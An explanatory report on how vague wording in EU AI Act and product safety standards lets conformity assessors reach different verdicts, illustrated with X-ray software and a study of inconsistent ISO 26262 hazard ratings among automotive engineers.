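# Interpretive latitude in AI standards and inconsistency between conformity assessors

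## How does an AI product come to be judged compliant, and by whom?

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. In the European Union, many products that can hurt people, from toys to pacemakers, go through some form of it before sale. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, extends conformity assessment to the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The assessor may be the firm that made the product, an outside company or a public authority.

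Many of the requirements depend on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Two firms can read that clause differently, and each can defend its reading as compliant. Interpretive latitude is the room a clause leaves for such readings. It raises two worries that people often confuse. One is that assessors will reach different verdicts on the same product, and the other is that they will all pass a product that is not safe enough.

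### From the law to the CE mark

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already covers, for example, a firm's software that reads chest X-rays and flags collapsed lungs. From August 2028, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will cover it too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, delayed those rules until then, partly because the standards were late.

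Both laws set essential requirements without prescribing how to build the software. In *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes these requirements as results to attain or hazards to deal with. It gives two reasons for this approach: manufacturers can choose their own technical solution, and lawmakers need not rewrite the law whenever technology changes. It also expects the requirements to be worded precisely enough for an assessor to apply them even where no standard exists.

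The detail normally comes from a harmonised standard. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), and their committees draft the text. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that notified bodies and authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the same text before it is cited gives no such presumption. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the citation of the first of the AI Act's standards to 14 October 2026.

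The presumption applies only to the requirements that an annex to the standard lists as covered, according to the *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024) from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of representatives of all the member states. The manufacturer must still analyse the risks of its own product, because the standard may not cover all of them. If the X-ray firm follows a standard on managing changes to software, authorities will presume that it manages changes properly, but not that the software can recognise a collapsed lung in a child.

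Standards are also voluntary, with minor exceptions such as the symbols on medical labels. The X-ray firm may ignore a cited standard and use its own method if it can show that the method is adequate. A notified body cannot require the standard, but it must consider available harmonised standards even when the manufacturer does not claim to follow them, so a cited standard tends to become the benchmark for everyone.

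To claim that it follows a standard, a firm must meet every requirement marked "shall", but it can depart from recommendations, which are marked "should". Suppose a standard says that the provider *shall* test the system on patients like those it will serve, and *should* do so in at least three hospitals. A firm that tests on such patients in only one hospital still conforms. (In a regulation, "shall" binds everyone within the law's scope, whether or not they have agreed to follow it.) A "shall" can also be loose. "The provider shall test on sufficient data" requires some testing but leaves the reader to decide how much.

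Working from the law and standards, the firm compiles technical documentation that covers its risk analysis, the measure it took against each risk, the design and the test results. The assessor therefore judges largely from evidence that the firm itself has gathered and arranged. A notified body may accept the manufacturer's own test results if it justifies doing so, but under the European Commission's guide this is not enough, and the body is expected to run further tests following the applicable procedure.

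If the verdict is favourable, the firm, rather than the assessor, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, with the notified body's number beside it if one took part. The firm stays responsible for the product's compliance whatever certificate it holds. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the file and make the firm correct, withdraw or recall the product.

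Software can change after it has been assessed. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. "Provider" is the Act's word for the developer that markets the system under its own name.

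### Certifying the organisation and certifying the product

An assessor can examine how a firm works or what it has made, and the two kinds of certificate are easy to confuse. EU product law sets out eight procedures, called modules A to H. A notified body examines the design or a specimen of the product under module B, and checks every unit under module G. Under module H, it assesses the firm's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, production, testing and correction, but issues no certificate for the design. A variant, H1, adds a design examination.

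A good quality system makes a good product more likely, but it does not establish that a particular version of the software can detect collapsed lungs. This limit applies to the AI Act's first standard, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as a set of requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. It also applies to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring a presumption of conformity under the Act either. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final legal text.

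The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies. Where that procedure applies, the body must examine both the quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and keep the quality management system under surveillance.

### Who judges

The least demanding arrangement is internal control, in which the firm assesses itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the AI Act's version in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and verifies that its development process matches that documentation. No one outside the firm has to see the documentation before the product goes on sale.

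For riskier products, the law requires a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. Many notified bodies are private companies. On its page about them, the European Commission describes their work as a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest. They must be independent and impartial, and they may not advise a client on designing the product they assess. But the manufacturer can choose any body designated for the procedure, in any member state, and it pays the fee, which gives the body a commercial interest in keeping the client.

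Cars go through type approval instead of CE marking. The manufacturer applies to an approval authority, the national public office that approves types of vehicle or vehicle system, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt or the Dutch RDW. A technical service, often a commercial test organisation, examines the vehicle on the authority's behalf, but the authority makes the decision and signs the certificate. The manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to.

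Article 43 determines which of these assessors evaluates an AI system. The table combines the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the 2026 amendments.

| AI system | Assessor |
| --- | --- |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
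| Biometric systems where neither exists, or where the provider has not applied them in full | A notified body |
| Other uses on the Act's high-risk list (Annex III, points 2 to 8): critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider alone |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI requirements added to that assessment |
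| AI in vehicles, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery (Annex I, Section B) | Whoever the sector's own law requires; Article 43 does not apply |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission itself adopts as an alternative to harmonised standards.

In the third row, the developer of a system that screens job applicants or scores borrowers certifies its own system, even though the law classes it as high-risk. The Commission can later bring notified bodies into these areas, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

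In the biometric rows, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if the procedure calls for one and police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system. The Blue Guide regards combining the two roles as inappropriate in general, since the same office would then oversee products it had approved.

The X-ray software belongs in the fourth row. Medical device law sorts devices into four risk classes, and software that supplies information for diagnosis is ordinarily in class IIa or higher, where assessment by a notified body is compulsory. That obligation also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. Under the amended Article 43, as the European Parliament and Council adopted it, the medical device assessment must also cover the AI requirements and the quality management system required by the AI Act, so the firm goes through only one procedure. A notified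 body that already handles medical devices may assess compliance with the AI requirements if authorities have checked its independence and competence against certain of the Act's criteria. It has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards throughout. The amended article keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. How demanding those standards turn out to be therefore matters a great deal, because a manufacturer that follows them can avoid outside assessment.

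### One certificate opens the whole market

Once the X-ray software carries its CE mark, the firm can sell it in every member state. Member states may not require changes to a product covered by harmonised EU law or add conditions to its sale. A hospital in Lisbon may therefore rely on the judgement of a notified body in Warsaw that nobody in Portugal chose. An EU type approval for a car is likewise valid in every member state.

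When a firm can choose its assessor, the most lenient assessor matters more than the average one. Suppose that 30 notified bodies can certify the software and that each, independently, has a 5% chance of passing a certain weak file. A firm that picks one at random has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the 30 would pass the file is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. This figure is only an illustration, because real firms cannot try all 30 and real assessors are not independent of one another, but a firm that already knows which body is lenient can apply to that one directly.

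EU law provides some protection against this. Notified bodies must inform one another of refusals, and they must take part in coordination groups or at least apply the documents those groups produce. But according to the European Commission's guide, the groups' recommendations should cover only technical aspects of assessment, including the meaning of particular parts of a standard, and not the interpretation of the legislation. The groups are therefore not meant to resolve a disagreement between two bodies over what "appropriate" means in the law itself. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding answer, as the Medical Device Coordination Group notes in its guidance, and the Court can rule only on cases brought before it.

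### Safety arguments, reliability and validity

The assessor has to judge the safety argument behind the paperwork, that is, the reasoning that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. An invented safety argument for the X-ray software could run as follows.

- Claim: in the hospitals that buy it, the software will miss at most 3 in 100 collapsed lungs.
- Evidence: on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs from four hospitals, it missed 12.
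- Reasoning: the buyers use similar machines and treat similar patients, so the miss rate will stay close to the one in the test.

Such an argument is called a safety case when it is written out in full, with every claim broken down into smaller claims and each of those tied to evidence. The argument can be weak even if the evidence is sound. Suppose that the four hospitals X-rayed their patients standing up, but one buyer wants the software for intensive care, where staff X-ray patients lying down with a portable machine. The figure of 12 in 1,000 is still true, but it no longer supports the claim. An assessor who checks only that the firm ran a test carefully will miss the problem, which is in the third line.

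Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or the same assessor at different times, reach the same verdict on the same case. Validity is the degree to which their verdicts are correct.

Suppose five notified bodies assess the X-ray firm's file, and all five accept it without asking how the patients were positioned. In intensive care, the software then misses 15 in 100 collapsed lungs. The five decisions were perfectly reliable, since they all agreed, but they were wrong. If two of the bodies had refused the file, the decisions would have been less reliable but more valid.

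Disagreement between assessors shows that something is wrong. If the question has one right answer, a three-to-two split means that at least two assessors answered incorrectly. If the clause allows both readings, each side may have applied the law correctly, and the clause is the problem. Five assessors who agree may still all be wrong, so checking their answer requires a measure from outside the panel, such as the product's miss rate in hospitals after sale, or a test file in which a researcher has planted a known flaw.

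## Why do standards leave room for interpretation?

A standard's wording can leave room for interpretation in four ways: it can use an evaluative word without a threshold, let the firm choose the method or metric, leave the scope unclear, or require a process without stating what result it must achieve. One clause often combines several of these.

### Four kinds of latitude

Evaluative words are the easiest source of latitude to spot. The AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to have "appropriate statistical properties", which Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give as an example of the Act's deliberately open wording. Suppose 2% of the X-rays in a firm's training data come from children. The firm can call that appropriate because children will make up 2% of the patients its software is used on, while a competitor can call it inappropriate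 because 2% is too few for the software to learn what a child's lung looks like.

A clause may also require a measurement without specifying the metric. The Act's documentation rules require "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons", but neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe a metric for a given context, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026). The choice of metric can decide which of two products looks better. The example below compares two invented systems, each tested on the same 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a collapsed lung.

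| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lungs missed | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 600 | 100 |
| Share of all X-rays judged correctly | 94.0% | 98.9% |
| Share of collapsed lungs found | 98% | 90% |

System B is more accurate overall, but System A finds more collapsed lungs. The firm could compare them by counting each missed collapsed lung as *U* false alarms. System A then scores 2*U* + 600 and System B 10*U* + 100, so A is better whenever *U* is above 62.5. The firm cannot determine by experiment whether a missed collapsed lung is more than 62.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even assuming such a factor exists is ethically contestable, since it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

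Scope is unclear when the text does not specify which hazards, users or conditions it covers. *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* (Goodman, 2023) quotes the 2021 draft of the Act, which required human oversight to limit risks even "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". If a firm sells medical software for adults only, a doctor may still use it on a newborn. One firm will consider that foreseeable and test for it, while another will print "adults only" in the manual and hold the hospital responsible for any other use. The robustness requirement has the same gap. A provider must decide which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which disturbances it has to withstand, which *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls robustness "of what" and "to what".

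Finally, a law can require a procedure and leave the outcome open. Article 9 of the Act makes risk management a "continuous iterative process", and *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) treats it as an example of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* defines this as regulation that directs organisations to plan towards a public goal and lets them choose how to reach it. The X-ray firm can hold every meeting and update every register while its software still misses problems in the lungs. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but "acceptable" is another evaluative word with no threshold.

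Making one part of a requirement precise still leaves the other parts open to interpretation. If the law replaced "appropriate" with "at least 95% accuracy" but let the firm choose the metric, System B would pass on overall accuracy and System A would fail, even though A misses a fifth as many collapsed lungs as B.

### Why the drafters leave gaps

Standards leave room for interpretation partly because of how committees agree on a text. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, reports interviews with 16 experts from JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee that drafts the AI Act's standards. One defined consensus as a "lack of a sustained opposition", and two put the majority needed at around two-thirds. Many of the experts work for competing companies. Members have a reason to object to a precise requirement that would exclude their product, but not to looser wording that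 every product meets.

The car industry has had the same experience with ISO 26262, its standard for failures in vehicle electronics. *Automotive System Safety*, a book for engineers, explains that the drafters chose wording many experts could agree on, and that companies that all intend to comply now follow different practices. This account is based on one engineer's judgement, not a survey.

Some people suspect that companies keep standards vague on purpose. One of Gornet's interviewees thought that the largest technology companies shared an interest in having no standards, or "empty standards". *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, accuses Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others of creating "permissive, light-weight standards". By Gornet's count, transnational companies supplied almost a third of the 218 members of the working group behind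 the main AI standard, while governments and universities together supplied about a quarter. But membership shows who follows the discussions, not who writes the text, and consensus among rivals would tend to loosen the wording even if no company wanted that.

The range of products a standard covers matters at least as much. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter should exclude some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, so its maker cares most about precision, the share of selected videos that are safe. A shop may accept false alerts if the system catches most thieves, so its supplier cares about recall, the share of thieves caught. A standard that covers both products cannot prescribe a single metric. For a narrow class of products, EU drafters can be very precise. Pouget and Zuhdi describe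 the Commission's specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV, which sets the number of experiments, who should administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds to exceed.

Precise texts also go out of date. One of Gornet's experts said a standard takes almost three years to develop, and wondered whether those for AI would be obsolete before publication. Revision is slow too. ISO 26262 came out in 2011 and its revision in 2018. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems. Its part on software dates from 2010 and recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems, because engineers cannot check AI piece by piece as they check ordinary code. It therefore offers little help to a firm that wants to use AI safely. Drafters who expect the technology to change have good reason to write "state of the art"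 instead of naming a technique, and there may be no settled technique to name. Hallensleben, writing as chair of JTC 21 in *Generative AI and international standardization*, says standards for generative AI are at an early stage because standardisation relies on a level of technical maturity.

A committee could not settle how much risk is acceptable even with unlimited time. Pouget and Zuhdi report that members of CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they feel they lack both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agree, and want such decisions to stay within the democratic process.

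Standards and legislation can end up relying on each other to settle the same question. Goodman examined an international technical report on bias in AI that describes ways of measuring bias but does not define when bias is unfair. The report notes that profiling by age may be unacceptable in hiring but critical in choosing a medical treatment. It refers readers to legislation and to their own organisation's strategies and values for the threshold, while the legislation relies on standards for the detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, calls this a regulatory gap, since neither the Act nor the standards are likely to answer the political questions that the Act's requirements raise.

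### The case for open clauses

Legal scholars have long compared rules and open clauses as ways to write a command. A rule sets the exact requirement in advance ("drive no faster than 50 km/h"), while an open clause ("drive at a reasonable speed") leaves it to be decided by whoever judges the conduct. Legal scholars call open clauses "standards", which is confusing because a technical standard may contain both rules and open clauses.

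Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice between detailed rules and open clauses largely in terms of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because drafters must work out the answer beforehand. Open clauses tend to cost more to use, because everyone who acts under them or judges those actions must work out what they require. Which is cheaper therefore depends on the number of cases. If a detailed test for one type of software costs €2 million more to develop than the word "appropriate", and each assessment under "appropriate" costs €20,000 more in advice and argument, the test pays for itself after 100 products. If only five firms in Europe make such software, the open clause is far cheaper.

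Precise rules can also be too strict for some products and too lenient for others. A requirement to test on at least 1,000 patients would exclude software for a disease with 300 known patients in Europe, and it would admit software for a common disease that should have been tested on 50,000. An open clause lets the firm choose evidence that suits its product and lets the assessor ask for more when the stakes are higher.

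Leaving room for interpretation also lets developers use better methods. Coglianese and Crum discuss the example of a rule that bans AI developers from using racial variables. Under such a rule, a model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban can stop developers from finding and fixing the problem. Regulators usually know less than developers about such effects, and AI has too many uses for anyone to map them all in advance. Coglianese and Crum would therefore require firms to search for risks and manage them continuously, under outside scrutiny.

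They cite results from other fields. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made firms plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They also warn that success is never guaranteed. The analogy is weak in one respect, because nobody counts unfair rejections by hiring software the way health authorities can count cases of food poisoning. They would still limit latitude in some areas, expecting an AI-assisted car brake, for example, to pass the standard test for brakes.

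A fixed test can do harm because firms design for what it measures. Cary Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives examples from performance standards, which fix an outcome and leave the method to the firm. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Adults struggled with them too, and many left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators also tested air bags on dummies the size of an average man, until it emerged that bags meeting the standard endangered children and smaller adults. In both cases, the firms had met a precise requirement. An assessor free to ask whether the product was safe for everyone likely to use it might have noticed the problem earlier.

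### The case against them

Firms that must guess what a clause means will sometimes guess wrong. Kaplow argues that conduct is more likely to reflect the law's content under a rule, provided that people can find out cheaply what the rule requires. Medical device makers faced this problem with a requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible", whose history Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) trace in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. The international standard on risk management for devices had let firms take cost into account. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of 2012 ruled out economic considerations. But a firm can nearly always add one more safety measure, and an industry group of notified bodies reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to put the economics in a separate document, so firms went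 on weighing costs outside the file that the assessor reads.

Conformity assessment rarely produces precedents that show later firms how much a standard requires, as court judgments eventually do in ordinary legal disputes. Notified bodies normally keep their reasoning confidential, and when a provider assesses itself, no outsider rules on its interpretation before sale. One firm after another therefore bears the cost of interpretation, which Kaplow weighs against the savings in drafting.

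Unclear rules burden some firms more than others. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that the lack of clarity in the EU's data protection law hurt small and medium-sized firms disproportionately. A large company can pay for lawyers and for a seat on the drafting committee. Others can buy advice from committee members. One of Gornet's interviewees, who runs a small company, described telling businesses that his side was writing the standards that would regulate them and could help them comply. Two firms with equally safe products may therefore have very different odds of approval.

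The most serious objection to an open clause is that it lets the firm decide. In the example of the two X-ray systems, the firm would choose the value of *U* despite its commercial interest in the answer, and the patients whose condition the software will miss would have no say. Goodman expects that without settled rules, AI providers will set thresholds by their own commercial values and interests. A more precise technical standard would only partly solve this, since a committee made up largely of private parties would then choose the number. Pouget and Zuhdi would rather have the Commission set some thresholds together with civil society. They suggest that for software that evaluates job applicants, a consistent gap of 20% between the scores of different groups could trigger further investigation, with a lower threshold for access to medical care.

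### Useful variation and inconsistency

Different outcomes under the same clause are sometimes justified. For example, a hospital might use X-ray software only to decide which images its radiologist reads first, while a remote clinic uses another product with no radiologist on call. An assessor could reasonably accept the hospital's software if it misses 5 diseased lungs in 100, but require the clinic's to miss no more than 1 in 100. The word "appropriate" allows for these different limits, which reflect how much harm a mistake would do in each setting.

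Suppose two notified bodies receive the hospital product's file, with the same evidence and intended use. If one certifies the software and the other refuses, the difference cannot come from the product. Their decisions are inconsistent, even if both bodies can defend their reading of the law.

Statistics on assessors easily mix differences in strictness with differences between applicants. If one body refuses 10% of its applicants and another refuses 30%, the second may be stricter, or it may attract less experienced firms with weaker files. To find out which, a researcher has to give both bodies the same file.

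## Do automotive experts give the same hazard the same rating?

For *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues asked three groups of engineers to rate the same two hazards using ISO 26262, the standard for failures in vehicle electronics. For one hazard, the ratings ranged from the second-strictest grade to no grade at all. Carmakers and suppliers apply the standard to their own products, so the people who rate a hazard often work for the firm that will pay for the safety measures.

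### How a hazard gets its grade

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 imagine hazardous events, which are malfunctions in particular driving situations, such as a car accelerating by itself while a pedestrian crosses ahead. They rate each event on three scales.

| Class | Severity (S): how bad the harm is | Exposure (E): how often the situation arises | Controllability (C): how many drivers or other road users can avoid the harm |
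| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe, possibly life-threatening injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Less than 90% |
| 4 | (no such class) | On almost every drive | (no such class) |

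A high C class therefore means the event is hard to control. A table in the standard converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strictly the firm must develop the function. The levels run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. A rating of QM ("quality management") is below A and means the firm's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) shows that the table amounts to adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals give QM, and an event with a 0 on any scale needs no ASIL.

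Suppose that four engineers rate the car that accelerates by itself.

| Engineer's view | S + E + C | ASIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Often fatal, arises on almost every drive, few drivers could react in time | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |
| The same, but at least 90% of drivers would brake in time | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| The same again, but the situation arises about once a month | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | B |
| The same again, but the victim would probably survive | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | A |

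The most worried and least worried engineers differ by only one class on each scale, but the first arrives at the strictest grade and the second at the lightest. If the second engineer went one class lower on any scale, the result would be QM.

Adding up the classes can also hide disagreement. Ratings of S3, E3, C2 and S2, E3, C3 both give ASIL B, so two teams can agree on the grade while disagreeing about how badly people would be hurt and whether they could escape.

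### Unclear borders between the classes

Exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of total operating time it takes up, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). If a commuter drives over a level crossing on every trip, the frequency suggests E4, but the car spends only a few seconds of each trip on the rails, so the share of operating time suggests a lower class. The borders between classes are also vague, since a situation that arises eight times a year falls between "a few times a year" and "once a month or more".

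The German carmakers' association has published a catalogue that gives exposure classes for common driving situations. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) warns that even with well-tabulated data, ratings can vary between experts, and the same expert can give different ratings on different attempts.

Controllability has numerical thresholds, but it is hard to establish whether a vehicle meets them. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, a firm would have to put 299 randomly chosen drivers through the situation without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). To show that at least 90% can, it would need 29 drivers. Firms can ask experts to judge controllability instead. Galaske, Farid and Bengler, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, note that an industry code of practice accepts expert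 reviews but sets no quantifiable requirements for them.

### The workshop

Khastgir and colleagues recruited 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessments. Eight were specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262, and four were engineers who applied its principles in their work. Nine worked for suppliers, two for carmakers and one in research. All came from North America or Europe.

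The vehicle was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. It had no steering wheel, pedals or safety driver, only an emergency stop button. The two hazardous events were the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking when it should not.

The participants sat in three groups of four. In each of four 25-minute rounds, each group had to agree on its ratings for both events. The organisers mixed the groups after rounds one and three, but each table kept its moderator. Before round three, the organisers handed out written rules for rating severity and controllability. Participants could interpret these rules as they saw fit but were not to question their validity.

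| Round | Written rules? | ASILs for the collision | ASILs for the unintended braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In round two, all three groups rated the collision's severity S3, so the gap between ASIL C and QM came entirely from exposure and controllability. Some of these experts thought the pod needed the second-strictest development process in the standard, while others thought normal quality procedures were enough.

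The agreement on unintended braking in round four is weaker than it looks, because one group rated the severity S2 and the others S1. A group's exposure and controllability classes must add up to 6 to reach ASIL A from S1, and to 5 from S2. The groups therefore also disagreed about exposure or controllability, and that disagreement offset the difference in severity. Such a match could fairly easily happen by chance, since three groups picking at random from QM, A and B would all agree one time in nine.

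### Why the rules did not bring agreement

The severity rules depended on what the pod hit and the speeds of the pod and the other party. For a pedestrian walking towards the pod at 5 km/h, the severity rating was S1 if the pod was travelling at 10 km/h, S2 at 15 km/h and S3 at 20 km/h. The controllability rules depended on how hard the pod could brake, its speed, its distance from the obstacle and the time left before a collision.

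But the description of the collision did not give the pod's speed. A group that assumed 10 km/h and a group that assumed 20 km/h could both follow the rules correctly and end up two severity classes apart, a difference of two ASIL levels. Khastgir and colleagues attribute the continuing disagreement to the groups' different starting assumptions about the pod and the hazard.

The organisers had also shortened the rules for the workshop by removing factors such as the type of collision and the slope of the road. The experts filled the gaps with their own assumptions, and their controllability ratings varied more when they used the rules than when they didn't.

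The experts' ratings of the collision varied more for exposure than for severity or controllability. The organisers had set no rules for rating exposure, because their earlier analysis with other experts had suggested that everyone would choose E4. One group reported that experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently, and wanted to know where the product would be used.

Two of the three groups still felt that the rules made the process more objective, but the third objected that the rules were open to interpretation. Khastgir and colleagues revised the rules in response. For later workshops, they planned to add worked examples, a longer introduction, more detail about each situation and rules for exposure, and to keep revising until all groups agreed.

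Even full agreement would not make the ratings right. For example, the workshop's rules covered a pod that could brake at 0.4 to 0.8 g and was less than 6 metres and less than a second from a collision. They rated it C2 if it was moving at under 11 km/h but C1 at 11 to 16 km/h, which implies that the faster pod is easier to control. Groups that followed this rule would have agreed on a doubtful rating. Khastgir and colleagues left the validity of the rules to future work.

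### How much weight the workshop can bear

The workshop involved only 12 people, in three groups, and one unusual vehicle, so it cannot show how often ratings differ across the industry. Each group settled on one answer, which may have hidden disagreement among its members. Some of the disagreement between groups may have arisen because the participants knew less about the pod than the experts who had carried out the full safety analysis, and several asked for more information. They also had to assume that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, written for passenger cars, applied to a pod.

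The evidence that the rules helped is weaker than the evidence that ratings varied. By round four, everyone had discussed the same two events three times with changing colleagues, and no comparison group did every round without the rules, so repetition alone might have made the ratings for unintended braking converge. According to the paper's abstract, the approach "demonstrated reduction in variation", but the ratings converged for only one of the two events.

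### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 defines controllability by whether the driver or other people at risk can gain enough control to avoid the harm. Nobody is driving the pod, so one engineer might choose C3, reasoning that nobody can take over. Another might choose C2, reasoning that the pedestrian can jump aside or the passenger can press the emergency stop.

The workshop's rules relied instead on how well the pod itself could brake, which puts the pod in the driver's role. This is hard to reconcile with the standard's method. *Deriving a representative variant* explains that engineers are supposed to rate a system without its internal safety mechanisms. Whether the pod's brakes count as internal depends on where the firm draws the boundary of the system it is rating.

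Removing the driver can raise a fault's grade by two levels. Suppose a fault in an ordinary car gets S3, E4 and C1 because almost any driver would brake in time. These add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. If nobody is driving and the engineers choose C3, the total is 10 and the same fault gets ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) predicts that some systems will move to higher ASILs for this reason as vehicles become more automated.

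*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes rating controllability through two properties, "transferability" and "predictability". Engineers would record the evidence for each, including tests with deliberately introduced faults, so that a reviewer could trace how they chose the class. Two teams could still disagree, but they could see where their reasoning differed.

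### The cost of a high grade

A higher ASIL means more work. For C and D, ISO 26262 highly recommends comparing the finished code with the model it came from, and for D, also injecting faults into the software. At lower levels it merely recommends these tests.

Khastgir and colleagues say the industry is constantly drawn towards lower ASILs to keep development costs down, and they see this as one source of inconsistent ratings. They did not measure the effect, but an engineer who cannot decide between C2 and C3 knows that C2 will save the firm money. If the same engineer also cannot decide between E3 and E4, choosing the cheaper class both times lowers the ASIL by two levels, although each choice is defensible on its own.

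Engineers also face pressure to rate hazards higher. *Deriving a representative variant* notes that the 2018 edition of the standard calls for conservative ratings. Engineers may also have to defend their ratings in court. Beckers, Holling and colleagues (2016), in *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems*, describe a course in which a retired industry lawyer introduced students to the standard's legal implications. The students learned that a firm's safety documents form the basis of its defence after an accident, and that they would have to sign their names to the analysis.

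### Other evidence on agreement

Beckers and colleagues also tested how well junior engineers could rate the hazards of an electronic steering lock. The eight participants were master's students with one to four years of part-time work in the car industry. The researchers compared the students' risk-rating entries with their earlier analysis, and a senior safety engineer judged any that differed. On average, 84% of the entries were correct. Five students got all eight entries right, one got seven, one got four and one got three. Discussion in two groups raised the average to 87.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

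These students had an easier task than the experts in the pod workshop, because they were rating a familiar kind of part in a car with a driver and had a template and a list of driving situations to work from. That may explain the better result, although their study compared them with a reference answer, while the workshop compared groups of experts with each other. Even with the template and list, the students found the standard's examples of severity, exposure and controllability insufficient.

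*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger body of ratings. It contains 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial projects, all about vehicles that produce drive force when they should not. Two safety engineers independently reviewed each analysis and agreed on about 90% of the content, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

That is a high figure, but unlike the pod groups, the reviewers had all had the same training, including on borderline cases, and were checking existing analyses, which is likely to produce more agreement than rating a hazard from scratch. The 90% covers written descriptions of the hazards as well as the ratings. Even if two engineers agreed 90% of the time on each of S, E and C, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three only 73% of the time (0.9³).

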